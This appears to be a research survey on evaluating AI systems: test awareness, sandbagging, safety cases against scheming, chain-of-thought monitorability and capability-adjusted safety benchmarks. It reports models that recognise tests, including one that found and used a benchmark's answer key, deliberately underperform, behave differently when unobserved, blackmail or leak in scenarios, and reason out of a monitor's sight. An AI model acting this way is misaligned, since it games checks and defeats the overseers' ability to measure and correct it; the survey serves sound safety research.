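Knowing when one is being tested is part of situational awareness, which roughly means knowing that one is an AI system and what circumstances one is in. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, count a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, can recognise which stage it is in (such as training, testing or deployment), and knows that these facts apply to itself. To illustrate the last condition, they imagine that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He doesn't look for any until it occurs to him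 that he may be Brad Pitt. Similarly, a model could know how safety tests work but not use that knowledge.

Test awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, is one part of situational awareness. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark, covers it along with other parts. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), the benchmark has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories.

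Models can learn about tests from papers and code in their training data. Berglund and colleagues examined whether a model could act on information it had only read by training GPT-3 on statements about imaginary chatbots, such as "Pangolin answers in German." They then asked it to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German or giving an example. The model failed when the training data repeated each statement in the same words, but had some success when the data included 300 different wordings of each one. Larger models did better.

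### How recognising a test distorts it

| What the test measures | What a model that recognises the test might do | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Deliberately perform below its ability | Too low |
| Capability | Look for the answer key | Too high |
| Propensity | Behave better than in real use | Too reassuring |
| Propensity | Behave worse, because its actions have no real consequences | Too alarming |

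*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed from the style of some web-research questions that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, then found and used its answer key.

In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, and rarer when they introduced reasoning about being tested. This is good evidence that test awareness can change a result, because the researchers altered the awareness directly. Training against scheming had also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the apparent improvement may have come from the models recognising the tests.

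Running more tests doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one agent always reports failed copies honestly in tests and never does in real use, while another reports them honestly half the time in both. If the hospital averages results over equal numbers of tests and real tasks, both agents score 50%. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that such an average can't be used to tell the two agents apart. In their own example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and passes because the acceptable limit is 10%. If the rate is 20 percentage points higher in real use, the model schemes 25% of the time there.

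Some conclusions from a test hold even if the model recognised that it was being tested. For example, a model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of doing it.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It differs from ordinary failure, where the ability is missing, and from refusing for safety reasons. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) also distinguishes sandbagging that researchers induce to study it from sandbagging that arises from what the model has learned.

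Both kinds have appeared in experiments. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites a study by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their general performance. It also cites a 2024 study in which some frontier models underperformed strategically as part of spontaneous scheming. The first study shows that models can sandbag selectively, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so unprompted.

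Sandbagging is performing below one's ability, and *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that it is hard to detect because testers may not know what that ability is. The paper compares a model's answers in a plain version of a task with its answers when a high score would lead developers to remove some of its capabilities. This comparison works only if the model does its best in the plain version.

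Another check comes from psychologists who test whether patients are faking memory loss. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each should get about 25 right. Guessing would produce a score of 10 or less fewer than one time in 1,000, so such a score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models instructed to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list rather than avoiding right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* describes pilot data in which Llama 3 8B chose option E or F 58% of the time.

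If the right answers are spread evenly across positions, a model that favours certain positions scores about as well as one that guesses, so it appears not to know the answers. Its uneven choices may still reveal what it is doing. Checking for below-chance scores finds only extreme cases, since a model that gets 60% when it could get 90% is still far above chance.

### Measuring test awareness

To measure test awareness, researchers show a model transcripts from tests and from real use, and ask in several ways whether each came from a test. The share of answers that say "test" is the transcript's score. They then calculate the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting half:

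AUROC = P(test scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose three test transcripts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two real ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can give nearly every transcript a high score for being a test and still have a high AUROC. In *ShutdownMod* (2026), real transcripts had an average score of 0.807 and test transcripts 0.966, yet the AUROC was 0.942. A cut-off of 0.95 correctly identified 90% of the tests and 91.8% of the real transcripts.

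Even this accuracy would leave a model uncertain in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, only about 1% of the conversations it flagged would be tests. These false alarms may not matter to a model whose goal is to look safe, since it could behave well in every conversation it flagged and lose little. Missing a test would be worse for it. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing each of 20 tests, there would be an 88% chance that it missed at least one. That chance would be lower if the misses were not independent, and they may not be, because similar tests may share the same telltale signs.

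Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a human baseline of 0.819 from that study and compares it with models' performance on chat transcripts. The best model's 0.83 also covers agent transcripts, so it doesn't show that the model had overtaken people.

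*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models, using 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The twelve models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model scored highest in each of the three closed families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google).

Small differences between these scores mean little. Every model rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in scores. The scores for the twelve models don't correct for this. Li and colleagues also picked the best set of questions for each model, and found that using a fixed set could lower the AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the difference between many of the models. Their real transcripts came from public sources,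 which may not resemble any company's traffic.

The method measures capability, because it asks the model directly. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. But it is an upper limit only if the model answers honestly, and neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether it does. A model that deliberately underperformed on this test would look less aware than it is.

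### Measures that disagree

Nayan and colleagues examined whether 37 open models could tell tests from ordinary use. On chat transcripts, 24 did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Many seemed to be recognising the layout of a benchmark question more than its purpose. When the researchers varied layout and purpose separately, the best score fell to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. A model that relies on layout might mistake a nurse for a tester if she pasted in a multiple-choice question from her training course.

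The researchers then compared six measures, including the score on chat transcripts, the score with layout controlled, and signs of test awareness in the models' internal activity. Only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests changed their responses to harmful requests less when the presentation changed (a correlation of −0.79). This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect the most test-aware models to adapt the most. But the models were fairly small, and being told about a test is different from noticing one.

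On average, the models complied with 18% of harmful requests. This fell to 13% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12% when it said that the situation was real. The models may therefore be responding to any sign that a request is serious, rather than to grading in particular.

What a model says about being tested is also a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished tests from real use, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. But at least 94% of the models' responses to an honesty test contained no sign of test awareness, and the prompt-level correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19. A supervisor who reads only the output could therefore miss most cases in which a model recognizes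 a test. Frequent statements about being tested are still a warning, and the paper reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model made them so often.

### Size and training

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and concluded that test awareness grows with model size, following a power law. They left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous, and they linked the anomaly to reports that Qwen's training data contained benchmark questions.

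Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, disputes this. He argues that the earlier study tested too few model sizes per family to reveal dips, and he found no sign that Qwen had memorized the benchmark he used. He measured the internal signal in 11 models and also asked each one directly. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Parameters | Internal signal (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
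|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |

With 400 questions, AUROC differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance, but Gemma's decline is too large for that. The internal measure may also suit some models better than others, because it relies on a pattern that Manek derived from 203 pairs of artificial prompts. That can't fully explain Gemma's decline, since its accuracy when asked also fell. A rough upward trend across many families can coexist with declines within one, but Manek's results are good evidence against a law that holds for every family.

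Training after the initial stage seems to matter more than size. Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07, while tuning a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. By their trend, a model would have to be 5 to 270 times larger to gain as much. Some of the gain may be better elicitation, because an untuned model may recognise the test but fail to answer the question properly. But Heidari and colleagues, who measured internal activity rather than answers, found a signal in untuned Olmo models that grew stronger after the first stage of tuning. Extra training in reasoning at length made no reliable difference in Nayan and colleagues' tests.

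Test awareness rises with general ability from one release to the next, but a bigger model isn't necessarily better at it. The newest closed models' higher scores could therefore come from their training, their size or both.

### Arguing that a model can't scheme

If scheming requires certain abilities, a developer can argue that a model without them is safe from it. Google DeepMind made this argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, summarize the reasoning, which concerns use inside the company:

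1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled people.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on tests of these abilities, so it lacks at least one of them.
3. Therefore it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't depend on the model's goals, which are much harder to establish. The conclusion follows if the first two steps are true, but the reviewers doubt both.

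The reviewers dispute the first step by pointing out that severe harm has happened under ordinary oversight without any stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. Only the CrowdStrike loss exceeds the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a model could scheme without stealth, but they do count against DeepMind's headline claim, which covers severe harm of any kind.

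The second step depends on how much the tests cover. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail these because it uses tools badly or gives up too soon, rather than because it lacks situational awareness. Most of the tests also took place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that builds up over several sessions.

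Barrett and colleagues conclude that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably do what these tests require, but only weakly support the broad claim that it lacks the awareness or stealth that would matter in real use. They judged each claim by asking how much more likely the failures would be if it were true than if it were false. For example, suppose there is initially a 20% chance that a model has an ability, and a model without it always fails. If a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If it would fail 90% of the time, because the test is too narrow or the model deliberately underperforms, a failure lowers the chance only to about 18%.

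Sandbagging is a particular problem for this argument, because a model with situational awareness might use it to fail the tests of situational awareness. DeepMind listed sandbagging and test awareness among the possible weaknesses of its case, but the reviewers found no argument for ruling them out. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC of 0.76 in EvalDetectBench shows that it had some ability to recognise tests when asked, so failing DeepMind's tests didn't mean it had no test awareness. The score doesn't show that the model used this ability to fail on purpose.

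The reviewers judged DeepMind's safety case by standards suited to a deployment decision. They had little contact with the company and couldn't establish whether it had used the case for such a decision or published it as research. DeepMind intended the case to cover only the model's immediate successors, for four months. The reviewers wanted a firmer rule for when it expires, because it depends on models lacking certain abilities that developers are improving. Situational awareness, like many of the skills used in deception, also makes an agent more useful. On EvalDetectBench, Google's newest model scored 0.87.

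## Reasoning without writing the steps down

When the hospital's agent decides whether to admit that a copy failed, it may work through the decision in its chain of thought, where a supervisor can read it. If it can decide without writing out its reasoning, the supervisor sees only the report.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2025)* defines monitorability as whether a monitor, such as a person or another model, can tell from a model's chain of thought if the model is taking dangerous actions. Faithfulness is whether the chain of thought reflects the model's actual reasoning. A chain of thought that leaves out most of the reasoning but mentions a plan to lie to a manager is unfaithful, but a monitor can still use it to detect the plan.

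Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. If so, any misbehaviour that takes more reasoning than a model can do without writing should leave some written trace.

### What fits in one forward pass

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token takes one forward pass, a run through the network's layers from first to last. A layer can do a huge number of calculations at once, but the number of layers is normally fixed, so a single pass can do only a limited number of steps in sequence.

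Some tasks involve a lot of work but few steps in sequence. To add up 1,024 numbers, a large group of people can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in 10 rounds. Other tasks don't divide up like this, such as scrambling a number by a complicated rule, then scrambling the result, and so on 1,024 times. With a good scrambling rule, nobody knows how to skip ahead, so extra people don't help.

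Each token the model writes becomes input to its next pass, so it can get around the limit by writing down an intermediate result and continuing from there. A supervisor can read that result too.

*Ceiling of a Task (2026)* proves a version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Without its chain of thought, a transformer can do only what one pass can compute, regardless of its training. A fixed number of extra passes doesn't remove the limit, because the chain has to grow with the size of the problem. Such results describe what happens as problems get larger, so researchers still have to measure how much a particular model can do in one pass.

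### Think Fast

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describe *Think Fast*, a June 2026 study that tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on questions from 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. The researchers used prompts and output format restrictions to stop the models from reasoning in writing before they answered. The main results mostly use questions with very short answers, because a model writing a program can reason in the comments.

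The researchers then estimated a 50% time horizon for each model with METR's method, which relates a model's success on a task to how long the task takes people. They used measured times for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for the rest. As a second measure of difficulty, they ran o3-mini, an older reasoning model, eight times on each question and recorded the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a correct answer.

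GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes, or 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. The study extends work by Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a similar horizon on mathematics, about 3.5 minutes. Neither figure is precise, and the confidence interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes.

The horizon without a chain of thought doubled every 373 days. Ward and colleagues compare this with METR's original doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. The two horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4 and then diverged, because most of the later progress came from written reasoning. Over two years, a horizon grows 16-fold at the faster rate and about 4-fold at the slower one.

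This is the clearest example so far of a capability that matters for safety growing at a different rate from overall performance. Models were becoming more useful much faster than they were becoming able to reason without writing the steps down, which was good news for supervisors.

The difference between the two doubling times is less certain than it looks. They come from different kinds of task, and the confidence interval for the 373 days runs from 167 to 691, which includes the other doubling time of 182 days. A commenter on *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* pointed out that using only questions with measured human times gives 349 days, with an interval from 166 to 1,883. The commenter also found that only one kind of task in the main set took people more than half an hour. The researchers replied that the trend changed little when they left out any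 one benchmark or added longer tasks.

Some of the questions also test memory more than reasoning. If a model has memorized the answer to a problem that takes people five minutes, its success looks like five minutes of reasoning, which makes the estimated horizon too long. Other errors make it too short. Reasoning models rarely have to answer at once, so they may score lower than they would with better elicitation. Ward and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on unseen reasoning, which is reasonable only if memorized answers had little effect.

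### A jump with GPT-6 Astra

Ward and colleagues' median forecast was a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, seems to have passed this already. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute measured Astra's horizon on competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that the result may be too high because some of the problems could have been in Astra's training data.

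*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* agrees with this, giving 15 to 40 minutes, but its estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail longer tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so it missed too few questions for a reliable estimate. Fitting the usual curve to the short-answer benchmarks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would fail every one, gave 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that had become too easy gave 9 minutes. One commenter thought Astra might well solve many tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and would say only that its horizon is probably above 8 minutes.

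The raw scores don't need this assumption. The table shows how often two models answered correctly without a chain of thought.

| Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups where each result leads to the next | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (arithmetic puzzles on a grid) | 3% | 15% |

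Astra is clearly better, but its improvement is uneven. The horizons the researchers could estimate for individual benchmarks ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions. A single horizon is therefore a poor guide to whether Astra could reason unseen about a particular kind of plan.

At the earlier rate, going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 minutes would have taken about two and a half to four years. If the estimates for Astra are roughly right, supervisors can't rely on unseen reasoning to keep growing slowly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

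### Opaque serial depth

Developers can calculate one limit on unseen reasoning before they train a model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this limit, opaque serial depth, as the length of the longest computation a model can do between one readable point and the next. Each operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, and simultaneous operations together count as one.

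The example is a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results. Units in the two layers then replace any negative total with zero.

| Part of the network | Steps in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Multiply (1), replace negatives (1) | 2 |
| Second layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2), replace negatives (1) | 4 |
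| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers in pairs (2) | 3 |
| Whole network | | 9 |

For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, the same method gives

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the model's maximum length this comes to 11,662, compared with 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters. A model 27 times larger is therefore only 2.6 times deeper, and doubling the length of the text adds just 20 steps.

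These figures are upper bounds, since there may be a shorter way to compute the same results. They also don't measure what a model has learned. Gemma 3 27B had the same bound before training, when it could do nothing useful.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes more precise rules for what counts as readable in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth (2026)*. Reasoning in ordinary text counts if the model first learned to write by imitating human text, even if later training has made the reasoning hard to follow. Redwood Research also gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

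depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ T + 17)

Here width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. A model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. Writing a longer chain of thought within that length doesn't raise this figure, because every token is a readable point. But some experimental models pass their internal state from one step of reasoning to the next without turning it into words. With 1,000 such steps, the depth would be about 5.2 million.

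A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, falls in between, because looping multiplies its depth by the number of loops. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses this design. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might copy the technique and take it further. Redwood Research thinks greater depth may have contributed to Astra's lower monitorability, but says the cause is unclear.

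The result also depends on what people count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, writes by repeatedly revising a block of text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* calculates that DiffusionGemma is 28.6 times as deep as a comparable Gemma model if people can't interpret what it passes from one revision to the next, but 1.1 times as deep if they can.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought (2026)* found that frontier models can also use meaningless filler tokens to do more unseen computation before they answer. When researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after competition mathematics questions, Astra's score rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens let the model calculate more in parallel but hardly increase the number of sequential steps. A supervisor would learn nothing from reading them. However, the experiments used artificial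 tasks, and the paper doesn't claim that filler would help a model get realistic misbehaviour past a monitor.

### Being able to hide reasoning and hiding it

Even if a model needs its chain of thought to do a task, a monitor reading it may miss what it is meant to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports such failures on hard prediction tasks. The hospital's agent, for instance, might need to write out its calculations to produce a schedule, yet decide in a single forward pass to leave out the backup. The monitor would then see the calculations but no reason for the omission.

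Training can also make chains of thought less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability (2026)* identifies badly specified rewards as one cause and lists others that researchers have raised, including pressure from monitors and accidentally using the chain of thought in grading.

Ward and colleagues measured how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and they note that some models write it out even when they don't need to. The horizons therefore don't show that models are hiding their reasoning. A model with a 30-minute horizon that always writes out its reasoning may be easier to supervise than one with a 3-minute horizon that writes as little as possible.

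Ward and colleagues think three minutes of unseen reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They doubt it is enough for a complicated long-term scheme. So the hospital's agent could decide to report a failed copy as a success without writing down its reasoning, but it would probably have to write something down to plan a theft that takes from Monday to Saturday.

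An agent can reason before every action without writing the steps down, but in a standard transformer these short stretches of reasoning don't simply add up to a long one. A conclusion reached in the last layers of one pass can affect later passes only through the agent's words or actions, which a supervisor can see. The agent might still hide a message to itself in ordinary-looking text. The horizons don't include this kind of reasoning, so they could understate how much a model can do without a monitor noticing.

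## Methods that separate one capacity from another

Ward and colleagues could measure unseen reasoning on its own because a prompt can stop a model from writing down its steps. Testers can't isolate most capacities this way. For example, they can't remove a model's general knowledge to see how well it would judge the hospital's schedule without it. Researchers therefore adjust scores for general ability, rate the demands of each question, test the parts of a task separately, or model the answers to individual questions.

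### Adjusting for general ability

Suppose Planner's developer says a new version is safer because it scores ten points higher on a safety test. If scores on that test mostly follow general ability, the developer may simply have trained a larger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting general progress as progress in safety, and it measures how many safety benchmarks make this possible.

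One method is to use the first principal component of models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks as each model's capability score. For 26 chat models, this component explained 71% of the variance. The next step is to calculate the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
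|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that get round safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

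Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but flattered users more, which suggests that scores on tests of knowledge and tests of behaviour can move in opposite directions. The models were from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train against flattery, so the link between capability and flattery may not hold for newer ones.

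A test's design does not reliably show which capacities it separates. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading sentences to ordinary language questions to test whether a model can withstand an adversary. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with capability, about the same as the 0.62 for the original questions.

The scoring rule matters too. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. For a model that always reports the same confidence,

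Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 85% confidence is underconfident but has a score of 0.06. The second model scores much better only because it is more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' data, performance on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, compared with only 0.20 for performance on a measure of calibration error alone.

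A test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If more capable models really are better at noticing that a schedule wipes the only backup, scores on even a perfect test of that skill would rise with capability. But a higher score would then be poor evidence that the developer had done any extra work on safety.

### Comparing models of equal capability

Two safety tests may agree only because both follow capability. Partial correlation estimates how closely they would agree among models of equal capability. If x and y are the two safety tests and c is capability,

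partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xc · r_yc) / √((1 − r_xc²)(1 − r_yc²))

Suppose the safety tests correlate with each other at 0.6, and with capability at 0.8 and 0.7. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, between them, so

partial correlation = (0.6 − 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = 0.04 / 0.43 ≈ 0.09

Among equally capable models, one safety score would therefore be almost no help in predicting the other. But with only 18 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.55.

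Noise in the capability score also means that the adjustment removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose the two safety tests correlate at exactly 0.56, so the adjusted correlation should be zero. If a fifth of the variance in the measured capability score is noise, the adjusted correlation is 0.21 instead, which an analyst might mistake for a separate safety trait.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the adjustment to tests of AI agents. R-Judge tests evaluation by having a model judge whether records of agents' actions show unsafe behaviour. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. The researchers tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, but only 18 had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and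 only five on AgentDojo.

They measured capability by combining scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They ranked the models on every measure, predicted the other rankings from the capability ranking, and correlated the prediction errors. The table shows how the scores related to three further tests. The numbers for the safety tests are partial correlations from 19 to 21 models.

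| Score | Success at ordinary tasks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (unadjusted) | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge (average accuracy on safe and unsafe records) | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The only strong partial correlation is between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test. Both measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement among models of similar knowledge suggests a tendency distinct from knowledge. The strength of the correlation is uncertain, since the researchers got an interval from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the developers. The study could also easily have missed other correlations, because it had less than an 80% chance of detecting any weaker than about 0.62.

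More capable models tended to do better at ordinary tasks but also to blackmail and leak more in fictional scenarios. The correlation for blackmail and leaking weakened from −0.44 to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40 models. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge seemed less safe on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64, but among 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

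AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models and one of the lowest GPQA scores. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or tried them and failed. Adjusting for knowledge can't show which it did, because neither MMLU nor GPQA tests whether a model can use tools.

R-Judge's main score, F1, has a different fault: it doesn't directly count harmless records that a model correctly recognises. A program that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results. The choice of score also affects whether evaluation seems to depend on general ability. Average accuracy on safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, but for accuracy on safe records alone it was only 0.16.

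Even a perfect adjustment for general ability would not measure how dangerous a model is. If one model deceives people well because it does everything well, and another because it has a special talent for deception, the adjustment makes the first look ordinary even though its deception is no less harmful.

### Rating what each question demands

Adjusting for capability compares models with one another, so the results depend on which models are included. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead provides guides for rating questions on 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five concern knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

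Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to "5 or more". In a well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for modelling minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks for the abilities they demand. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say such ratings can be used to find out what a benchmark measures and to predict which questions a system will get right. For example, the ratings showed that a civil service examination presented as a test of logical reasoning also made substantial demands on many other abilities.

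To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group questions by the level they demand on that scale. From each group, they exclude questions that demand a higher level on any other scale. They then fit a curve to the model's success rates and define its ability as the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Llama 3.1 405B's ability in natural science was 4.3.

Unlike average accuracy, this measure of ability depends little on how many hard questions a test contains. Llama answered 62% of the selected science questions correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability score at 4.3. Testing more models would not change that score either.

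The resulting profiles separate some capacities that an average score combines. Among 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Reasoning models did better at logic, mathematics and modelling other minds, which is one of the skills deception requires. The result for modelling other minds is tentative because only about 300 questions tested it.

The researchers also trained a simple statistical program on the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. They used AUROC to measure how well the predictions separated the questions a model got right from those it got wrong. The average AUROC across the models was 0.84 for familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

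Microsoft's article *ADeLe*, on the version later published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy at predicting the results of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on new tasks. The preprint reports AUROCs for predicting these models' results of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. The 88% may be an AUROC for familiar tasks rather than accuracy on new ones.

Using GPT-4o as the rater is a weakness, because a language model might underrate a demand that it fails to detect, and GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models tested. The researchers compared its ratings with a consensus of five people and report an average agreement of 0.86, but they call this figure an index of agreement in one place and a rank correlation in another. The difference matters because a rater that scored every question one level higher than people did would still have a perfect rank correlation with them.

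The ability scores of the strongest models also depend on the assumption that every model would fail at level 20, which gets half of the total weight in the curve fit. Some models still succeeded more than half the time at level 5, so the questions alone could not show where their success would fall to 50%.

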